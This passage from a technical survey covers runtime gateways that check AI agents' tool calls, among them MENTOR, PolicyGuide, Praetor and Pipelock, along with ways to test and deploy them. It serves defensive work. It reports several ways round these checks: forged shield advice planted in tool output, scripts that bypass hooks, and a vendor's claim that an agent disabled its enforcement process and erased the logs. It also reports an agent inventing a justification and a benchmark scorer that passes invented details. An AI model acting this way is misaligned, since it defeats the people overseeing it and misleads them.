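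Their example is a controller for a 100-liter hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds one or two liters per second, the outflow is between zero and one liter per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 liters breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank could gain six liters before the controller may close the valve again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters.

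The shield derives this limit from a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment then chooses any flow that the tank model allows. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in that region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents violations and never blocks an action unnecessarily, provided the model of the environment is correct.

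A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

Replacing a blocked action is easy when the only alternative is a valve's other setting, but it is harder with tool calls, because an arbitrary permitted call in place of a refund could be useless to the customer. MENTOR suggests a replacement call and leaves the agent to issue it, rather than substituting one itself.

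### How MENTOR turns a manual into rules

MENTOR starts from a manual written for people. In Anand and colleagues' example, an agent books business trips under three rules:

- **P1:** Check the distance before any booking.
- **P2:** Don't book a flight for a distance below 500 km.
- **P3:** Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

MENTOR translates the rules about order into LTL. For a trip from *x* to *y*, P1 becomes

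¬(booked_train(*x*, *y*) ∨ booked_flight(*x*, *y*)) W checked_distance(*x*, *y*)

and P2 becomes

G(distance_small(*x*, *y*) → G ¬booked_flight(*x*, *y*))

An agent could satisfy both by checking the distance and then stopping. A third formula therefore adds the duty to finish the job:

F(booked_train_ok(*x*, *y*) ∨ booked_flight_ok(*x*, *y*))

Here "ok" means the tool confirmed the booking, so a failed attempt doesn't count. Because MENTOR tracks each route separately, a short distance on one route doesn't rule out flights on the others.

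P3 concerns an argument, so it becomes a condition on the call itself. If the class is "business", the history must record both an urgent reason and the lack of an economy seat. An SMT solver, which Progent and Agent-C also use, can find argument values that meet such conditions without trying every possibility.

Three language models produce these rules once for each manual. A translator drafts them, and an evaluator writes sample traces and labels each one compliant or not. A conventional program then applies the draft rules to the traces and reports any disagreement with the labels. The translator can revise the rule or contest the label, and an orchestrator resolves any remaining disagreements by consulting the manual. Agreement between the models suggests that a rule is correct but doesn't prove it, because the translator and the evaluator can misread a sentence in the same way.

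### Unsafe and progressing calls

MENTOR turns the LTL formulas into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. Each state stores what the rest of the session must still satisfy. MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule now or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps to fulfill an open duty. The call `done` ends the session. For one route, the formulas give these marks:

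| State | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | Both bookings, `done` | `check_distance` |
| Below 500 km, nothing booked | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| 500 km or more, nothing booked | `done` | `book_train`, `book_flight` |
| Booking confirmed | | `done` |

The agent can make any call that isn't unsafe, even one that brings it no closer to a booking.

Anand and colleagues consider a tool call safe if it leaves the agent at least one compliant way to finish. This standard is weaker than the one for the water tank, where the controller must be able to stay safe whatever happens. A booking agent could hardly meet the stricter standard, because an airline can always reject a booking.

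A shield can't force an agent to book anything, but MENTOR comes close by blocking `done` and repeating which duty is still open. In the MANTRA tests described below, the shield stopped blocking `done` after 25 tool calls, whether or not the agent had finished. Without such a cap, an agent could get stuck when a route is sold out, unless the manual allows it to give up and the translated rule includes that exception.

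### The booking in five steps

The user wants to fly business class from Toronto to Chicago and mentions no urgent reason. Before the agent makes its first call, a language model called the labeler turns the request into a structured event that lists the two cities, "business" and "not urgent". This event triggers the duty to book the trip.

| Step | The agent's call | Verdict | Reason and advice |
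|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `book_train` | Block | P1. The agent should call `check_distance` first |
| 2 | `book_flight` | Block | P1 again |
| 3 | `check_distance` | Allow | The distance is 700 km. The booking is still open |
| 4 | `book_flight`, business class | Block | P3. The agent should book the same flight in economy |
| 5 | `book_flight`, economy class | Allow | The tool confirms the booking, so `done` is now permitted |

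Step 4 uses both kinds of rule. The game marks `book_flight` as progressing, but the condition on the arguments fails. The solver then searches for values that keep the route and satisfy P3, and finds the economy fare.

The labeler also handles free text in tool results. At step 3, it assigns the distance result either one label from a short fixed list, in this case "500 km or more", or no label. Everything after the labeling is deterministic, so a wrong label reliably leads to a wrong verdict.

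Anand and colleagues measured how much the choice of labeler matters. On one set of tasks, a shielded agent running on Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labeling, but on only 2 to 7% when unmodified open models did. Without a shield, the same agent succeeded in all five runs on 33% of tasks, so a shield with a poor labeler was much worse than no shield. On a second set, the choice of labeler made little difference. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels came close to GPT-4.1-mini, at 68% against 70%.

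### Advice in the prompt or in the probabilities

When MENTOR's prompt shield blocks a call, it returns advice as text in place of the tool's result. The text contains the relevant sentence of the manual and a suggested call with its arguments filled in. If a call runs but the agent still has duties to carry out, MENTOR adds a reminder to the result.

Some small models ignore this text. In one test, an agent running on Llama 3.1 had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. The shield blocked the agent from giving the food and named the required inventory check, but the agent tried other calls and then offered the food again. The agent ended the session without treating the patient.

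The token shield changes the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token as it writes a call. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names. For tokens that continue a progressing call, it adds η · *b*, where η is a fixed strength and *b* starts at 1 and grows with every step in which the agent doesn't make the call. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

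Suppose the model gives a booking a probability of 0.6, `check_distance` 0.1 and a harmless lookup 0.3, and each tool name is one token. The shield removes the booking. With η = 0.5, the value used in the tests, `check_distance` rises to 0.6, or 67% after rescaling. If the agent makes the lookup anyway and the model's own probabilities stay the same, *b* becomes 2 and the chance of `check_distance` rises to 79%.

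The finished call still has to pass the ordinary check, because the shield handles each argument separately and two values that are acceptable alone can be wrong together. This method needs access to token probabilities, and developers have to adapt it to each model's format for tool calls. It helped Llama 3.1 most on MANTRA. Stronger agents usually did better with the prompt shield.

### MENTOR's results

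The main tests use *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark by the same four researchers. It contains 285 tasks in six domains, with manuals that can exceed 50 pages. MANTRA separately generates a model of how the steps depend on each other and a set of checks for the agent's trace from each manual. An SMT solver then tests whether the two are consistent. Anand and colleagues used 191 tasks from four domains, two of which were adapted from τ²-bench, which builds on τ-bench.

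They ran each task five times and report Pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed. This is a demanding measure. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would score only 59%. The results for two commercial models, with standard errors, were:

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Haiku 4.5, no shield | Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
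| Operations | 47 | 62 ± 7% | 77 ± 6% | 64 ± 7% | 72 ± 7% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 43 | 49 ± 8% | 63 ± 7% | 58 ± 8% | 72 ± 7% |
| τ²-retail | 57 | 21 ± 5% | 40 ± 7% | 23 ± 6% | 26 ± 6% |
| τ²-airline | 44 | 34 ± 7% | 61 ± 7% | 55 ± 8% | 64 ± 7% |

All eight comparisons favor MENTOR, and together they are better evidence than any single result. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini went from 29 reliable tasks to 36 on Operations. Haiku 4.5 went from 13 to 15 on τ²-retail, a difference that could easily be chance.

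With the shield, Haiku 4.5 still succeeded in 67% of single runs on the airline tasks, but the shield made its outcomes more consistent across runs of the same task. The number of tasks it always completed rose from 24 to 28, and the number it always failed rose from 11 to 13. A deterministic check with a wrong rule would cause such repeated failures, but two more tasks are too few to show that this happened.

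The comparison with other guards used four open models as agents. The table gives their average success in single runs, which is easier to achieve than Pass^5:

| Domain | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 56% | 65% | 58% | 36% | 76% | 69% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 51% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| τ²-retail | 31% | 39% | 34% | 26% | 48% | 49% |
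| τ²-airline | 45% | 51% | 46% | 36% | 65% | 63% |

AgentSpec's rules came from MENTOR's translation loop, so badly written rules probably don't explain the whole gap. With Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four agents, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR's prompt shield on Operations (84% vs. 79%) and τ²-retail (51% vs. 49%), so advice seems to matter less when the agent can find the next step itself.

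Progent's policy-writing model almost never updated the rules in response to earlier results, so the history had little effect on its verdicts. In every domain, DynaGuard did worse than no guard, partly because of loops like the one with 50 blocked calls.

The same researchers built MENTOR and the benchmark, and both rely on formal rules extracted from a manual, which may favor MENTOR. The results on AgentOrca, a benchmark by other researchers, reduce this concern. The prompt shield raised Qwen3's Pass^5 on AgentOrca from 37% to 80% for banking tasks and from 23% to 92% for healthcare tasks. However, the exact numbers are less certain than the standard errors suggest. One table gives Qwen3 without a shield a Pass^5 of 45% on the 47 Operations tasks, while another gives 28% for the same model and tasks.

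Good results also require a strong translator. When a weaker model wrote the rules for Operations, the share of tasks Qwen3 succeeded at in all three runs fell from 64% to 34%. Running the shield is cheap, since labeling with GPT-4.1 cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task.

### Guiding a conversation

MENTOR checks only tool calls, so an agent can follow every booking rule and still give the user false information. Anand and colleagues don't recommend the shield for work that involves talking to people.

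In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), GPT 5.4 turns a customer-service policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault and asking for consent. Each time the user writes, a language model called the verifier finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and prompts the agent to complete it.

The timing matters because a conversation can go wrong before any risky call. A phone company's agent that skips the diagnosis and suggests a random fix has broken the procedure, even if it never changes the customer's account. Kang and colleagues prove that a perfect verifier can guarantee compliance only if it runs before every action that could be the first mistake. PolicyGuide doesn't meet this condition because the agent can take several actions between two user messages.

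In tests with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded rose as follows:

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

PolicyGuard, the team's earlier system, checks only calls that change data. The large gain in telecom makes sense because 54% of the telecom policy's requirements concern an ordered workflow, compared with about 5% for airlines and 4% for retail. The gain in retail isn't statistically significant.

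Putting the graph in the agent's prompt without a verifier didn't help it complete more of the permitted changes in any domain, so tracking progress outside the agent seems essential.

An agent can also complete a task without following the correct procedure. Kang and colleagues checked the order of steps on 40 telecom tasks. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs both succeeded and followed the procedure, compared with 17.5% without a guard.

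PolicyGuide is better at guiding an agent than at blocking it. It intercepts only the first unauthorized data change after each user message, so an agent that immediately repeats the forbidden call will succeed. If the verifier fails, the agent continues unchecked. The verifier also costs about $0.40 per conversation. A company could add fixed rules after PolicyGuide to block forbidden changes every time.

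### What advice reveals

Advice also reaches an agent that an attacker is steering. Dang's simulated attacker mapped most of Praetor's profile from verdicts alone. An explanation would speed up this mapping, and a suggested call could directly reveal the next permitted step.

Some rules are safer to reveal than others. A company loses little by revealing that agents must verify customers, because the procedure is not secret and is usually in the agent's own instructions. But a threshold for detecting fraud stops working once an attacker knows it, so for rules like this the gateway can return a general refusal and alert a person.

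Explaining a condition is also safer if the agent can't fake the evidence for it. In the business class example, MENTOR accepted an urgent reason only if the user's request contained one. In one run the agent invented a reason, and the shield blocked the booking. PolicyGuide similarly requires a tool's result to confirm facts about eligibility. In a test with 20 airline tasks in which users made persuasive false claims, 8.7% of attempts succeeded against PolicyGuide and 20.0% against the unguarded agent. These users were trying to mislead the agent, though, and weren't necessarily adapting to the verifier's advice.

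If the gateway's suggestion fills in a missing account number from the session's history, it could include one that an attacker planted in a ticket. The gateway should take such values from the company's records or the user's own request.

An attacker can also imitate the advice. MENTOR's prompt shield delivers it in the tool's output, where the agent also reads tickets and web pages, so text planted in one of those could look like a message from the shield. The gateway would still block a forbidden call, but the forged message could steer the agent toward a permitted call that benefits the attacker, such as a refund within the limits.

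## Testing a check and keeping it running

Designers test a gateway on tasks they choose. The company that installs it needs to know how it handles the company's own tickets, and whether it still works after a crash, a policy change or a move to several agents.

### A test procedure

The builder should settle the policy before testing and keep the test cases away from whoever tunes it. In Yang's evaluation of AgentTrust, for example, the normal rules gave the expected verdict on 95.0% of 300 scenarios. Adding four rules that match artificial domains in the benchmark, and are not meant for production, raised this to 97.0%. AgentTrust scored 96.7% on another 630 scenarios, but with patched rules, so Yang doesn't present those scenarios as a held-out test.

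The test needs harmless tasks that were not used to build the profile or the rules. The agent should attempt each task several times with the gateway and several times without it, because some tasks fail even without the gateway. The tester should count failed tasks, wrongly blocked calls, and how often the gateway asks a person, since a pass rate alone doesn't measure the work left to people. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) presents a gateway named TokenWall, which passed 37 of 38 harmless cases and sent none to a person, while three rival defenses sent every case to a person. With only 38 cases, TokenWall's true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

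The harmful cases should cover different kinds of fault, because different parts of a gateway catch them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts policy-violating calls into five categories, which apply to refunds as follows:

| Fault | Refund example | What the gateway needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The order number is missing | The tool's schema |
| Wrong current state | The order is already fully refunded | The company's current records |
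| Missing earlier step | The agent hasn't looked up the order | The session's history |
| Missing authority | The order belongs to another customer, or the approval has expired | Records of owners and approvals |
| Forbidden in any case | The item was sold as non-refundable | A ban that no approval lifts |

For each harmful case, the tester should add a harmless case with the same call but a different history, such as a refund issued after the agent has looked up the order. A gateway that blocks both has not enforced the rule about the sequence of calls.

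Tests should include attacks that arrive by several routes, such as tickets, tool results and the customer's own messages. Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with honest and manipulative users for this reason. Tools can also mislead an agent when nobody is attacking. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in tool responses, but they also introduced errors, removed fields, and added several plausible matches or far too much text.

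Some attackers in the test must be able to adapt to the gateway. Dang distinguishes a black-box attacker, who knows the agent's tools but not its profile, from a gray-box attacker, who also has some of the recorded traces. A cautious tester adds an attacker who has read the whole policy. Each attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the tester reports how many attackers succeed at least once, because a low success rate per attempt can mislead. Dang estimates that Praetor's argument checks reject about 98% of harmful arguments. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past these checks within about 35 tries. Dang's simulated attacker did much worse, succeeding against 1.2% of 1,000 targets, so the attempts were clearly not independent. Only a test with persistent attackers can show which of these two success rates is closer for a given gateway.

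### Measuring what memory adds

To find out whether history helps, the tester runs the same gateway again with a shorter history and then with none. Without history, the gateway is a per-call filter with the same policy, and it can't check rules that depend on earlier events. The tester should therefore try two versions of the filter. For the rule "no refund before verification", the strict version blocks every refund and the lenient one allows them all. Keeping history is worthwhile if the stateful gateway stops nearly as many attacks as the strict filter and fails nearly as few harmless tasks as the lenient one. Dang's comparison of Praetor with Aegis can't show whether history helps, because only Praetor had a profile made for each agent.

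Access to the history doesn't guarantee that a check uses it well. In a task that Anand and colleagues describe, an agent must check a program's tier and scan it for vulnerabilities before installing it, then archive the scan report. Three guards handled the history differently:

- Progent's rules looked only at each call's own arguments, and in all runs in this domain, its policy updates changed a call from blocked to allowed only once.
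- AgentSpec's rule read the earlier calls and correctly blocked the installation until the tier check had returned a result.
- DynaGuard read the earlier calls too. In one run it handled the scan correctly, but in another it overlooked that the agent had archived the report, and kept the agent from finishing.

### Three calculations

**False alarms over a whole task.** Yuan and colleagues found that Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a task of 20 calls is

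1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰ ≈ 21%

With only six errors, the true rate per call could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which would affect 8% to 41% of tasks. The errors were also not independent, since all six came from one kind of database query.

**No successes in a small test.** In Dang's test, 14 attack sequences matched a path in Praetor's profile and none of them succeeded. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 14 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)¹⁴. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

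*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/14) ≈ 23.2%

A tester would need 368 attempts without a success to bring the upper end below 1%. By the same formula, Aegis's perfect score on 48 attacks is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.4%. Only two of those attacks were attempts at data theft, and the upper end for that category is 84%. Even these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

**Rare attacks.** Suppose an attacker targets one session in 1,000, the gateway detects 90% of attacked sessions (an assumption), and it wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless ones, which was ShieldAgent's rate on recorded runs. Then 100,000 sessions produce the following alarms:

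| Sessions | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4.8% | 4,795 |

Only 90 of 4,885 alarms, or about 2%, are real. A company with 1,000 sessions a day would get about 49 alarms daily, and a person who has just dismissed 48 false ones may well dismiss the real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the gateway caught every attack, about 98% of its alarms would still be false.

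### Why published figures don't form a ranking

Praetor's designer reports attack success, ShieldAgent's designers report the accuracy of labels on recorded runs, and MENTOR's designers report Pass^5, the share of tasks that succeed in all five runs. A useless gateway would score very differently on the three measures:

| Measure | Published result | Gateway that blocks everything | Gateway that allows everything |
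|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (lower is better) | 2.2%, Praetor in structured workflows | 0% | 79% |
| Labeling accuracy | About 91%, ShieldAgent | 50%, if half the runs are safe | 50% |
| Pass^5 | 77%, MENTOR with GPT-5.4 mini on Operations | 0%, if every task needs a tool call | 62% |

Praetor's 2.2% doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completes, and MENTOR's 77% depends largely on the agent's own ability, so subtracting or ranking the two figures would be meaningless.

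Results from different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same measure and benchmark. On AgentDojo, attacks on unguarded agents succeeded 17.6% of the time in the LlamaFirewall tests, 39.9% in the Progent tests and 56.2% in one of the tests by Mou and colleagues. The agents and attacks differed, so a guard that let 3% of attacks succeed in one test might let far more succeed in another.

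The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Anand and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini five times on each of 43 tasks in MANTRA's Sneaky Sasquatch domain, and their tables score those runs in three ways:

| Measure | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| All five runs succeed (Pass^5) | 49% | 63% |
| Average single run (Pass@1) | 71% | 77% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (Pass@5) | 95% | 86% |

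MENTOR made the agent more reliable, but four tasks that the unguarded agent could sometimes complete became impossible or very unlikely to succeed. The middle row matters most to a company that runs each task only once.

*LEANGUARD* measures violations by having a language model judge whether each session contains an executed call that breaks the policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of τ²-bench sessions run without a guard. The judge in GuardianAgentBench disagreed with human annotators in 4 of 60 cases. If *LEANGUARD*'s judge erred as often, its errors could create or hide much of a 9.7% violation rate.

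### SOP-Bench and its scorer

A benchmark can also count incorrect runs as successes. SOP-Bench tests whether agents follow written procedures. In its patient intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as the patient's insurance status and then passes them to `registerPatient`. Anand and colleagues found that the simulated `registerPatient` tool ignores its arguments and returns the stored correct answer for that patient, and that the scorer checks only what the tools return. An agent can therefore register a patient with invented insurance details and still pass.

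Among the "successful" runs of unguarded agents, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that didn't match the lookups. Qwen3's recorded success rate was 29%, so its true rate was probably closer to 9%. With MENTOR's prompt shield, no successful run contained a mismatched registration, because one of the shield's rules blocks them. The benchmark's score doesn't reward that rule, so it understates the benefit of checking arguments. Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

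A builder can catch such a fault by first testing the scorer on altered copies of a correct trace. Each copy has one changed argument, one missing required step or two swapped calls, and the scorer should reject every copy.

### Looking for an independent comparison

Naik and colleagues observe that few benchmarks test guardrails on a common testbed. Their own benchmark, from July 2026, has 580 scenarios in six domains and runs on three agent frameworks used in production. It tests three simple guardrails that they wrote themselves, which check arguments, look for skipped tools and flag irrelevant calls. These recovered 19.9% of failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The benchmark doesn't rank guards published by other teams. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three frameworks.

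Naik and colleagues removed scenarios with several equally valid paths from the benchmark because these made scoring inconsistent. A behavioral firewall tends to raise false alarms in such scenarios, so the benchmark would make it look better than it is. The remaining scenarios are also short, with about two dependent steps on average, so they do little to test a gateway's memory. In the stronger models, 52 to 57% of failures came from leaving out a required call, which a gateway that only blocks calls can't repair.

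Another weakness of some comparisons is that researchers test their own guard against others, as in *StepGuard* and the comparisons by Mou and colleagues and by Anand and colleagues. *StepGuard* does use one agent model and change only the guard, so it fairly tests the guards' relative effect on that agent. A company choosing between two systems will learn more by running both on its own tasks.

### Where the gateway runs

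A check can be correct and still fail because the call never reaches it. There are four common places to put one:

| Placement | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Library hook, inside the agent's program | Tool calls with their names, arguments and session | Calls from code that doesn't use the hooked library |
| Tool proxy, between agent and tools | Every call that passes through the proxy | Tools built into the agent program, and direct connections |
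| Network proxy, at the edge of the machine or network | Traffic from any program, including scripts the agent wrote | Local actions, such as deleting a file |
| Operating system | Files, processes and connections of any program | The purpose of an action, such as whether a refund is due |

Aegis is a library hook. A developer adds one line of code, which modifies the installed model libraries so that each tool call goes to the gateway first. Yuan and colleagues state that the hook doesn't cover calls made outside those libraries. If the customer-service agent can write and run a script, the script can contact the payment service directly.

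Aravind's AgentWall works mainly as a tool proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. It can check calls to tools that the developer has connected through it, but checking shell commands that the agent program runs itself requires a separate plugin or wrapper. Yang's AgentTrust runs inside the agent's trust boundary. Yang assumes that no attacker has taken control of that environment and leaves that threat to other defenses.

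Pipelock is a network proxy. According to Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, the agent's process holds the passwords and keys but can reach the network only through the proxy, which holds none of them. The proxy searches outgoing requests for 48 kinds of credential, even in encoded form, and scans MCP messages. The agent can bypass the proxy unless network settings outside Pipelock block every other route from its machine to the internet.

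Pipelock's developer, Joshua Waldrep, objects that most agent security tools "only work while the agent keeps calling them." This is true of a safety tool that the model must choose to use, and of any hook that the agent can remove. It isn't true of a dispatch hook that the agent can't remove, because the framework calls that hook regardless of what the model writes.

An agent with shell access could realistically remove the check. The security vendor Jozu claims that an agent in its early tests, after hitting a policy block, used four commands to stop the enforcement process, disable its automatic restart, carry on and erase the logs. Help Net Security's *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls* reports this alongside the launch of Jozu's own product, so it is a sales claim and not an independent finding. But the risk exists even if the claim is false, because a program can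 usually stop another program that runs under the same user account and edit that account's files.

The gateway, its policy, its stored state and its logs should therefore be kept under a different account from the agent, or better, on a different machine. The gateway should also be the only component that holds the payment credentials, so that the payment service rejects an agent that bypasses it. Placements can be combined, with a hook or tool proxy supplying the session and arguments and network rules blocking other routes.

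### Keeping the state correct

Even with a perfect policy, a stateful gateway can give wrong verdicts if it can't tell which session a call belongs to. AgentTrust's record of an action includes an optional session identifier. A gateway that enforces history rules should refuse any call without this identifier, and the application, not the agent, should assign it from the authenticated ticket. If two customers shared an identifier, verifying the first could allow refunds for the second.

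Parallel calls cause a different error. Suppose the session cap is $1,000, the agent has paid $400, and two more $400 refunds arrive together. If two copies of the gateway both read the total before either updates it, each calculates $800 and allows its refund, and the session ends at $1,200. The gateway has to read, check and update the total as one step that no other call can interrupt, even when several servers share the work.

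Builders should test restarts separately. AgentTrust keeps its session history in memory, so a restart would erase it unless the builder stores it elsewhere. If a refund counter returns to zero, the agent can spend the whole cap again. If a Praetor session returns to its start state, it will probably block the agent's next legitimate call, because that call comes mid-task and few tasks start with it. The gateway should save its state before it forwards a call. If it crashes while a payment is in progress, it should count the payment as made until the payment service confirms otherwise.

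When the check itself fails, the gateway should fail closed, meaning it blocks the call. Pipelock blocks traffic on timeouts, unreadable messages and content too large to scan. Yang wrote 13 automated tests to check that AgentTrust falls back to "review" when it fails. Failing closed means a gateway outage also stops the agent, but the builder can limit the disruption by letting harmless lookups continue while payments wait. To test this, the builder can stop the gateway or its database in the middle of a refund and see whether any money moves.

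### Logs that reveal tampering

After an incident, investigators need to know which calls the gateway allowed and why. Praetor, Aegis and Pipelock protect their logs with a hash chain. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. For entry *n*, the gateway stores

*Hₙ* = hash(data*ₙ*, *Hₙ₋₁*)

so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If someone edits entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 6.

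The chain alone can't reveal tampering by someone who can rewrite the whole file, because that person can recalculate every later fingerprint. Praetor publishes the latest fingerprint to an outside log at intervals, and Aegis signs each entry with a secret key. Praetor's method doesn't protect entries written since the last publication, and Aegis's fails if the agent can read the key.

Another limit of Praetor's log is that it records only blocked calls. Investigators can't use it to reconstruct what the agent did, and the gateway can't use it to restore a session after a restart. A complete log records every call with its result, the verdict, the state and the policy version, but it still omits calls that bypassed the gateway. Comparing the log with the payment provider's records each day would find them, because a refund missing from the log must have taken another route.

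### Trial runs and policy changes

The gateway should start with a trial period in which it logs its verdicts but blocks nothing, as in Google's dry run mode. If a legitimate workflow occurs in one session in 1,000, the trial needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

These logs can contain extra false alarms when the check is stateful. Praetor's state doesn't advance when it rejects a call, but in a trial the call runs anyway, so the stored state falls behind and Praetor may flag later harmless calls too. Counting only the first flag in each session avoids this. A trial also can't show the benign task failure rate, because the agent never receives a refusal to recover from. The next step is to enforce the policy on a small share of sessions and compare their outcomes with the rest.

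A person must approve every later change to the policy, and the agent must have no way to submit that approval itself. Praetor follows this rule for additions to its profile. The reviewer can judge a change more easily by replaying recent traces under the old and new policies and reading only the calls whose verdict differs. The builder should repeat this replay for each environment. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), a runtime for agents, the settings for coding agents permit code changes in development but require approval in production, so a test in development never covers the production rule.

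### Work split across agents

Praetor keeps a separate state for each session, and session-based counters also cover only one session. This is too narrow when several agents share a task. One agent can read the fraud notes and pass a summary to a second agent, which emails it to the customer. Neither session contains both the confidential read and the email, so the rule against emailing after a confidential read never applies. Similarly, three agents can each refund $400 and together exceed a $1,000 cap without any session's counter reaching it.

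*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that individually permitted actions can together violate a rule even without an attacker, and calls for assurance over the whole lifetime of an execution. With several agents, an execution spans several sessions, so the gateway has to link its records to something those sessions share. It can count refunds by customer or order, give all agents on a task the same task identifier, and pass the "confidential" label along with every message between agents.

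A learned sequence is harder to share between agents. If the gateway feeds two agents' calls into one automaton, the calls will mix in orders that no recording contains, and the gateway will block harmless work. Data labels and counts of completed refunds don't have this problem, because they are the same whichever agent acts first. But a label stays with the data only if the gateway handles the message. If the agents can pass the summary through a shared folder or an outside website that the gateway doesn't monitor, the second agent receives it without the label, and the gateway allows the email.
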